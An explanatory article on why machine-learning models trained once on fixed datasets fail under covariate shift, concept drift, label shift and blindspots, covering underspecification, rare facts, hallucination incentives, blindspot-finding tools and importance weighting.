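# Why models trained offline on static datasets are brittle: blindspots, covariate shift and concept drift

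## What does it mean to train on a static dataset, and what is said to go wrong?

In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Usually they gather the examples, fit the model to them, and then put the finished model to use. A static dataset is a finite set of examples that is fixed before training starts and not extended in response to what the model gets wrong. Training on one is called offline because some other process (a web crawler, a hospital's record-keeping, a team of annotators) collected the data, and the model had no influence on what went in. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with online learning, where a model goes into operation before the data are complete and keeps updating as new examples arrive.

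Offline training is an old practice, but the largest current systems still mostly follow it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image generators, as typically trained on a fixed corpus. Critics call the resulting models brittle, meaning that they do well on data that resemble the training data and fail, often without warning, on data that do not.

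### Fitting a model to pairs

In supervised learning the training data consist of n pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer to it. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". Developers choose an adjustable function f, today usually a neural network, and a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the prediction departs from the right answer. Training adjusts f until the average loss over the examples is small:

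(1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers care about the true risk, the expected loss over all the emails the filter will ever meet, but they can't compute it because they don't have those emails. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), the empirical risk can stand in for the true risk if the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future emails. The average loss then converges to the true risk as n grows, and the f that minimises the average loss comes close to minimising the true risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, makes the same assumption by default for learning from a fixed batch. Its example is a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door and never updates.

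Self-supervised learning follows the same procedure, but the data already contains the answers. To train a language model, developers take a passage of text and use everything up to some point as x and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as y. No one has to label the data, so the training set can grow to the scale of the web. Minqi Jiang, then a researcher at Meta AI, explains in The Gradient's *Software²* that this one objective yields so many skills because predicting the next token well across internet-scale text requires learning the structure of translations, summaries, answers and computer code. Self-supervised learning also makes the same assumption about distributions, and nothing in the procedure prepares the model for text unlike the text it was trained on.

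### How deployment can differ from the data

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with right answer y. The training distribution gives these probabilities for the training data, the deployment distribution gives them for actual use, and distribution shift is any difference between the two. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. Every such distribution splits into two factors:

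P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is, given that input. Either can change without the other, so it is useful to distinguish them.

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether an email contains the word "invoice". Half of its training emails are spam, and the word appears in 40% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. So a quarter of all the emails contain the word, and 80% of those are spam. The filter's best rule is to block emails that contain the word and deliver the rest. This made-up example can illustrate three kinds of shift.

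| | Emails containing "invoice" | Spam among those | Spam among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25% | 80% | 40% |
| After covariate shift | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| After concept drift | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| After label shift | 13% | 31% | 7% |

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer to each input, P(y|x), stays the same. Here the company has moved the filter to its accounts department, where both suppliers and fraudsters write about invoices. Far more emails now mention invoices, but each one is exactly as suspect as before, so the old rule is still the best one. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to Shimodaira (2000).

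In concept drift, the right answer to the same input, P(y|x), changes over time. Suppose suppliers start to bill by email just as spammers stop using the word. A quarter of emails still contain it, so counting them would not reveal the change, but the filter is now wrong about 80% of the emails it blocks instead of 20%. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. At first, articles on houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. Once the reader has bought a house and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true.

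What counts as "the same input" depends on what information the model receives. A filter given the full text of an email might distinguish a real invoice from a fake one, where the one-word filter cannot. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift* that drift may come from changes in hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. Some concept drift would therefore become covariate shift if the input included more information, such as a date.

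Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the inputs that go with each answer, P(x|y), stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a dataset that is half spam and used on an inbox that is only 10% spam, the proportions in the last row of the table. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an email with the word is spam is then (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 31%, so blocking it is now wrong more often than right, even though neither spam nor legitimate email has changed. As in this example, label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, though Raschka's formula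 mistakenly holds it fixed. The exception is a task where the input leaves no doubt about the answer, and the Dive into Deep Learning chapter points out that label shift and covariate shift can then hold at once.

All of this assumes that the deployed model's inputs could have occurred in training. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, however rarely. More exactly, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. Suppose that no training email could have consisted of a single picture of a QR code. Such an email lies outside the support and needs its own category, because the training distribution determines P(y|x) only where it places some probability. Elsewhere, any value of P(y|x) is consistent with the training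 distribution, so there is no answer to whether the right label for the QR-code email has changed since training. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measures of change in P(y|x) become arbitrary when the supports do not match, and they propose comparing each deployment input with nearby training inputs instead.

A dataset can lack inputs even when they are inside the support. For example, a kind of email that makes up one in 100,000 will be absent from a random sample of 10,000 about nine times in ten. A blindspot is a kind of input on which a model fails because its training data contained too little or nothing of that kind. The term covers both rare inputs inside the support and inputs outside it, which could never have been sampled.

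Papers use these terms in different ways. Gama and colleagues call any change in P(x, y) over time "concept drift" and a change in P(y|x) "real concept drift", though they note that the terminology is not well established. Lu and colleagues deliberately use "concept drift" in the broad sense. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a 2012 naming scheme by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in which "dataset shift" covers the whole family of changes and "concept shift" is one member of it. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. From here on, "concept drift" means only a change in P(y|x) over time. When that change comes entirely from a change in the proportions of the answers, "label shift" is the more exact term.

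### The argument that brittleness is unavoidable

Engineers have long known that distributions shift. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) makes a stronger claim, that training on static datasets leads to "unavoidable brittleness". The 2023 journal version repeats this claim almost word for word.

The argument is that any finite dataset collected offline is incomplete, because the set of facts about the world is infinite, and stationary, because it is fixed by definition. Meanwhile, the world in which people use the model keeps changing, as new kinds of task appear and old questions acquire new answers. A model fit once to such a dataset will therefore have blindspots where information was missing, and will suffer from covariate shift and concept drift as the world changes.

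Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a virtual assistant that chats with users and uses other software to search the web, find and buy products, hail cabs, and recommend music and films. If its makers train it once on a fixed body of conversations, its predictions soon fall behind changes in culture, world events and language use. The assistant could experience all three kinds of failure. A shop whose checkout page resembles nothing in the training data is a potential blindspot, and a surge of travel requests every summer is covariate shift. Concept drift changes the correct answer to a question like "Which team does Messi play for?", an example from Yang and colleagues. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although Messi has since moved to Inter Miami.

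The premises are hard to dispute, but they support a weaker conclusion than the word "unavoidable" suggests. A model won't necessarily fail on a fact missing from its data, since the point of learning is to get unseen inputs right. Jiang and colleagues say that models trained on massive data can show impressive generality, and that test performance should improve further with more data. Some changes in the world also don't affect the tasks people use a model for. The premises do imply that a model must fail somewhere, but that is true of any learner. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs. If all the labels flip tomorrow while the pictures stay the same, no method can detect the change from the pictures. Robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how deployment relates to training. How often static training fails, and how badly,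 has to be measured.

### Why a fixed simulator counts as a fixed dataset

Jiang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning shares the fault of supervised learning, even though exploration is a standard part of the method, because most of it takes place in simulators. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by acting: it observes its surroundings, chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and receives a reward. An agent that only repeats what has earned a reward so far may never find anything better, so it explores, accepting worse results for a while in order to learn. Trial and error in the real world is expensive and sometimes dangerous, while a simulator can deliver billions of samples within hours.

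They call a simulator static if the set of things that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. An Atari game that starts in the same configuration every time is static. NetHack, a dungeon game, is also static even though its levels differ between runs, because a predefined set of parameters governs the differences.

A dataset defines a distribution over pairs (x, y). Similarly, a simulator, together with the policies the agent tries and the states it starts from, defines a distribution over trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. An agent that explores tries more varied policies and reaches trajectories it would otherwise have missed, but all of them were already possible in the simulator as programmed. Jiang and colleagues therefore liken this kind of exploration to choosing which examples of an existing dataset to train on, and how often. If their assistant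 learned to navigate simulated web pages, it could search those pages exhaustively and never meet a page design that the simulator lacks.

The Dive into Deep Learning chapter recounts a case in which a dataset and a simulator failed in the same way. Developers of a self-driving car trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

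The comparison describes the outer limit convincingly but is looser about what happens inside it. Nobody stores all the levels NetHack can generate, and the agent's exploration determines which situations it experiences, whereas a spam filter has no control over its emails. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is therefore not offline training in the strict sense, but like training on a dataset, it has a boundary that learning cannot move. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this boundary might be a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning. In 2022 they knew of no reinforcement learning results in which error on new tasks fell along a steady power law as training data grew, a pattern researchers had already found in supervised learning.

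### That models fail, and why

Jiang and colleagues attribute the problems with both kinds of training to "insufficient exploration". They use the term more broadly than is usual in reinforcement learning, to mean, roughly, choosing which data to gather so as to learn what is not yet known. Supervised learning on a static dataset involves no such exploration, and reinforcement learning explores only within the simulator. They propose a process that keeps seeking out new data from which the model would learn most, and they warn that merely recording a model's own use can narrow it instead. Jiang calls the work a position paper. It argues for the diagnosis without testing it experimentally, and he and his colleagues say they do not offer an exact solution.

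The diagnosis combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that blindspots, covariate shift and concept drift harm the performance of deployed models. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's results on data like its training data with its results in deployment. The second is that a lack of exploration causes the harm. A large drop in accuracy supports the first claim but is weak evidence for the second, because the drop could have other causes.

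Regular retraining can reduce staleness without any exploration. For example, a spam filter retrained every Monday on the previous week's mail may keep up with most changes. Jiang and colleagues reply that continual learning, the field that studies such retraining, does not address how to find the right data. That objection is strong for rare and novel inputs but much weaker for common ones, whose new answers will appear in any recent sample.

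A model may also learn the wrong thing from adequate data. Tamang and colleagues describe how models that minimise average training loss often pick up spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no stable connection to it. A different training method might fix that without new data. Simply collecting more data might also help, if a large enough dataset fills the gaps without anyone looking for them.

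A fair test of the causal claim would therefore hold the amount and date of the data constant, and vary only whether the people or programs collecting the data responded to the model's weaknesses. If models trained on data collected in response to those weaknesses fail less often, a lack of exploration was causing the failures. If they fail just as often, the cause was the age of the data, its quantity, or the training method.

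## How does missing data become a blindspot?

The training loss averages only over the examples in the dataset, so two models that give the same answers to all of them have the same loss, whatever they do with other inputs. Suppose that every training email containing "invoice" also has an attachment, and that no other training email has one. A filter that looks for the word and a filter that looks for an attachment are then equally good on the training data. They give different answers for an email that contains "invoice" but has no attachment, and the developers can't tell from the training loss which filter they have.

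When many models fit the training data equally well, the one training produces depends on the network's architecture, the optimisation method, and the random numbers that set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. These factors often lead the model to learn patterns that carry over to new inputs, which is why models get so many unseen inputs right. A blindspot arises where the learned pattern is wrong and the dataset has too few examples to correct it.

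### Models that pass the same test and fail differently

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates this with a textbook epidemic model whose two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate only that difference from early case counts. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both mean growth of about 10% a day. But in the first epidemic about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30%. A forecaster who fits the early counts may end up with either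 model, depending on the starting guess for D.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in deep networks. They trained the same model many times, changing little except the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. These copies shared a first stage of training on a much bigger collection of images and differed only in the final stage on ImageNet. They tested the copies on ImageNet's ordinary test set, corrupted versions of it, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

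| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets score almost the same on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varies more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. Copies with equal scores also make different mistakes. Two ResNets give different answers to 16% of the ordinary test images and to 51% of those in ObjectNet, although part of that increase is because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers.

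These results also show that underspecification can explain only part of the failure. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, with a standard deviation of only 2.4, so no choice of random seed would have produced a ResNet that handles pixelated images well. Most of the failure is common to all 50 copies. It must come from the data, architecture and training method they share, or from the difficulty of the images themselves.

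D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases where a spurious feature is predictive in the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis, so any model that minimised the training loss would use them. An underspecified pipeline, by contrast, lacks the examples needed to tell a good model from a bad one.

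Models that perform almost equally well on data like their training set can differ widely on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, from identical starting weights. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error on the held-out audiobooks had the highest.

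The same experiments suggest that more data of the same kind may not help. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the error gaps between groups of speakers varied more from seed to seed, but the gaps varied less when they reached 960 hours by adding more varied recordings. Variety may therefore matter more than volume, but a comparison designed to separate the two was inconclusive.

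Language models trained from different seeds disagree most where data are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models of up to 410 million parameters, training each size from five seeds. The models came to make similar predictions for frequent words, but their predictions for rare words ended up further apart than before training. Variation between seeds also makes models harder to compare. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how much this variation raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

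### Why blindspots are hard to notice

A blindspot does more harm when the model stays confident, and ordinary training does not ensure that confidence falls when an input is unlike the training data. A classifier typically turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on. A spam filter's probabilities for "spam" and "not spam" therefore add up to 1 even for an email that consists of a single QR code.

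A model's scores can also grow as inputs get further from its training data. Suppose a spam filter adds 1.5 points for each suspicious feature and converts the total s into a probability of spam with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If no training email has more than two of these features, the highest total in training is 3, which gives a probability of 95%. A harmless new kind of newsletter with six of these features would score 9, and the filter would give it a 99.99% probability of being spam, higher than for any email it was trained on.

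Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies only for the kinds of input in the dataset. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared two of them. The two copies' probabilities matched the actual rates of disease about equally well on images from four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly in this respect on images from a fifth type that the training data didn't include.

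Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade language models also encourages confident guesses. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will therefore tend to select models that guess.

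The usual test set does not expose the problem either, because developers often create it by setting aside a random part of the dataset, which has the same gaps as the rest. If the dataset has no photographs from the fifth camera, neither does the test set. Even when the test set includes a rare case, failing on it barely changes the average, since one failure among 10,000 examples lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, also examines how current evaluation practices obscure failures on rare cases.

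### Rare cases and excluded cases

The gaps that chance leaves in a sample can add up. Suppose a company collects 100,000 independent examples of the queries its service receives, and one situation makes up 1 in 100,000 of those queries. The probability that it appears in none of the examples is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

One such gap hardly matters, because the situation comes up only about ten times in a million queries. But there may be many rare situations. A thousand situations this rare would make up 1% of all queries. About 370 of them would be missing from the data, and these would account for 0.37% of queries. A service that handles a million queries a day would receive about 3,700 that its training data doesn't cover.

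The company cannot do this sum in practice, because it knows neither how many rare situations exist nor how likely each one is. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs neither number. It takes the share of examples whose kind appears exactly once in the data as an estimate of the probability that the next example will be of a kind not yet seen. In the company's data, the probability that a given rare situation appears exactly once is also about 0.37. So about 370 of the thousand appear once, and 370 out of 100,000 examples is 0.37%, the same figure as before. (This assumes that the other 99% of queries are of kinds common enough to appear many times.)

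The two quantities agree because each rare kind of example contributes almost the same amount to both. In a sample of n examples, a kind with probability p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected probability of meeting an unseen kind, and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of examples that are the only one of their kind. These amounts differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1 when the kind is rare.

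*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the estimate to facts in a language model's training data. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds because birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess the ones it has not seen. Most queries follow patterns, so for them the estimate measures how often a query is new to the model, not how often the model gets it wrong.

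Both calculations assume that the training examples are random draws from the queries the model will later receive, which is often false. If a collection script discards every email without text, the QR-code email can never enter the dataset, however common it is in people's inboxes. The Good–Turing estimate would stay at 0.37% even if such emails made up 5% of the mail, because it estimates what the dataset is missing from the mail the script would keep, not from the whole inbox.

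More data also helps with only one of the two kinds of gap. In ten million examples, a situation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 100 times, but the excluded email would still not appear. The fifth retinal camera was excluded too, and so are the loan applicants a bank turns down, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. To fill such a gap, someone has to change how the data is collected.

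### How accuracy follows frequency

A situation can also be present in the data but too rare for a model to learn it well. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for facts by counting, for each quiz question, the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open language model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the matching documents in a sample the researchers checked held relevant information.

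Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and language models given the right Wikipedia paragraph showed the same trend. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that matching documents cause higher accuracy on common facts, but it adds little evidence about rare ones.

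In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar relationship for images. They studied 34 models, some that match images to captions and some that generate images, and counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples improved performance by about the same amount. The pattern held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They also built a test set from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Caption-matching models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was narrower for the most capable models.

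A combination can be rare even when its parts are common. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP, a caption-matching model, on artificial images of paired concepts. CLIP's accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with how much more often the concepts occurred together in the training data than chance would predict. Nobody could collect many examples of every combination, since Udandarao and colleagues' 4,029 concepts alone form more than eight million pairs.

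Language models still do worse on rare facts, but the newest results suggest that failing to store those facts is not the main reason in the largest models. *NanoKnow* (2026) finds that nanochat, a small language model, is more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones, except in a smaller version that may lack the capacity to memorise much. In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need over a quintillion parameters, millions of times more than BLOOM, to match people on rare facts. But in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the largest had already stored nearly all of them.

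Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can produce it when given the passage that leads up to it in Wikipedia. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked differently worded questions about each fact without the passage. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often over 25 points less likely to be recalled. Reasoning let the models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

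So a wrong answer about a rare fact does not prove that the data lacked it, and letting a model think longer may help without any new data. Wikipedia is a favourable test, though, because developers probably prioritise it in their training data. Facts that appear only in obscure places may still be missing.

Passively collected datasets also tend to share the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same questions in five text collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four image collections, even though their makers had filtered them differently. A developer who adds another web crawl will therefore mostly get more of what was already common.

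### Looking for blindspots

The most direct way to find a blindspot is to test for it. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds of stress test. Developers can score a model separately on each subgroup, such as patients with a given skin type, or test it on data that differ from the training data in a known way. They can also change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and check whether the answer changes when it should not. These tests are precise and take little effort to run, but they find only faults that somebody thought to test for.

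Checking whether copies of a model disagree takes less foresight. If ten copies trained from different random seeds give ten different answers, the data probably did not determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging over such copies helped to detect out-of-distribution inputs and lower the model's confidence in them. The method fails when all the copies make the same mistake, as they would with the ink marks.

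Other tools, such as Domino and FACTS, automatically find clusters of test images on which an image classifier does badly and describe each cluster in words, so a developer might learn that the model misses turtles under water. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) point out that these tools cannot find this error if the test set has no turtles under water. Their tool examines the training images instead. It uses CLIP to break each image into recognisable concepts, then flags any concept that is unusually common in a class but not needed to recognise it. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

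Researchers can check such tools by planting a fault and seeing whether the tool finds it. In a benchmark that Choi and Lim use, each class of training images has its own irrelevant attribute, such as a background. For each class, the tool must find test images that show another class's attribute. Its score is the share of correct images among its top ten. On Waterbirds, a simple dataset of birds against land or water, Domino scored 90% and the newer tools 100%. On NICO++, a harder dataset, Domino scored 24%, FACTS 55–61% and ConceptScope 73–74%. So a perfect score on planted faults in one dataset is weak evidence that a tool will find the faults in another.

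ConceptScope can only find concepts that CLIP represents, and it cannot find a situation that is entirely absent from the dataset, because there are no images of it to analyse. Finding such cases takes information from outside the dataset, which people can supply. A company can pay people to search for inputs the model gets wrong, and pay them more when the model is also confident. The higher payment matters because routine checks often concentrate on the outputs a model is least sure of, and so miss confident errors. But people search where they expect to find errors, so the number they report does not show how many remain.

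## When does a change in the inputs alone make a model fail?

A model can get much worse in use without meeting any new kind of input, because a weakness matters more when the inputs that expose it become more common. Suppose a model receives inputs of two types, A and B. Type A makes up 90% of the training data but only 10% of what the model meets in deployment, and type B makes up the rest. The model gets 2% of the A inputs wrong and 20% of the B inputs. On a test set with the same mix as the training data, its error is

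0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

In deployment, its error is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

The overall error is almost five times as high, even though the right answers and the model's accuracy on each type are unchanged. This is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same.

Covariate shift can also lower a model's error. When the one-word spam filter moved to the accounts department, emails containing "invoice" went from 25% to 60% of the mail. The filter misclassifies 20% of those emails and 40% of the others, so its overall error fell from 35% to 28%. Covariate shift does harm when the inputs that become more common are ones the model handles badly.

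### Correcting the mix with weights

If developers know how the mix will change, they can make the training data imitate the deployment data. Write p(x) for the probability of an input in training and q(x) for its probability in deployment. The expected loss in deployment is a sum over inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) leaves it unchanged:

Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x)

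The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each input's loss is multiplied by q(x)/p(x), the importance weight. Developers can therefore estimate the deployment loss from training examples alone and train a model to minimise that estimate instead of the unweighted average.

In the example, the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for type A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for type B. Applying these weights to the test results gives 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 20% = 18.2%, so the developers could have known the deployment error in advance.

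The ratio is usually unknown, but unlabelled inputs from deployment are enough to estimate it. One way is to train a second classifier on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs to tell them apart. If it gives a probability c that an input came from deployment, that input's weight is c/(1 − c). A good classifier would give a B input a probability of 0.9, so its weight would be 0.9/0.1 = 9, as before.

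Weighting has a price, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A sample of 1,000 examples contains about 900 of type A and 100 of type B, so its effective size is

(900 × 1/9 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123

The weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 123 examples drawn from deployment. If type B were missing from the training data, p(x) would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

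### When weights change what a model learns

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that weighting can improve the trained model when the model family, the set of rules that training can choose from, does not contain the true rule.

For example, suppose a model must predict the square of its input, and the inputs are 0, 1 and 2. No straight line passes through all three points. If a developer fits a line to training data that are almost all 0s and 1s, the best line is close to y = x, which predicts 2 for the input 2 instead of 4. If the deployment inputs are almost all 1s and 2s, the best line for them is close to y = 3x − 2, and importance weights would lead the developer to it. A quadratic curve can pass through all three points, so the same curve is best for any mix of inputs and the weights change nothing.

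*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) proves the second case for models that predict probabilities. At every input, the true rule has the lowest expected loss, because any other rule's loss exceeds the true rule's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is never negative. The true rule therefore also has the lowest average loss, however common each input is. With enough data, unweighted training finds the true rule, and weighting only adds noise.

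Large neural networks can represent an enormous range of rules, but they may still need importance weights. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show that flexibility alone is not enough, using kernel ridge regression, a method that covers models from straight lines to very flexible curves. As data accumulate, the fitted curve approaches the best available approximation to the true rule, and which approximation is best depends on the weights. For example, a family of smooth curves can be very flexible but cannot represent a rule with a sudden jump. The more closely a family can approximate the true rule, the less the weights matter, which fits with evidence that larger models often cope better with covariate shift. Gogolashvili and colleagues also prove that capping the largest weights can speed up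 learning.

The remedy for the model with 20% error on type B depends on the cause of that error. If the model family is too simple to fit both types, training produced a model that fits A better than B, and weights can reverse that. If the family is rich enough but 100 examples of B were too few to learn from, weights cannot help much because they add no information about B, so the developers need more examples of it.

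### Why weights fade in deep networks

Importance weights can also lose their effect as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes differently, by ratios of up to 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same.

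The explanation lies in what happens after a network has learned to classify every training example correctly. Call an example's margin m the amount by which the network's score favours the right answer. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. An example with a weight of 9 then has a loss of

9 · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 2.2)

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by 2.2. Training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores, so the margins keep growing. A difference of 2.2 is large when typical margins are 3 and negligible when they are 300. For linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, earlier theory shows that training ends at the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights.

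L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stops the scores from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restores part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, restored none of it. Byrd and Lipton were not satisfied with L2, because it makes the weights' effect depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody knows how to choose that strength correctly.

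In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) blame the loss function instead. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. An example with a weight of 9 then has a loss of 9/m, the same as an unweighted example with a margin one ninth as large. This ratio stays the same however large the margins grow, so the weights keep their effect.

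They tested this on two tasks with unbalanced training data and balanced test data. The first task's training data had ten times as many cats as dogs. The second task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, where the four combinations of hair colour and gender had between 33 and 1,446 training images. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. It did better still when they exaggerated the weights by raising them to a power, so the theoretically correct weights were not the best in practice. But stopping training early also made weights useful with either loss, and discarding surplus examples of the common groups was a strong alternative. Weighting can therefore work in deep networks if developers change the usual way of training them.

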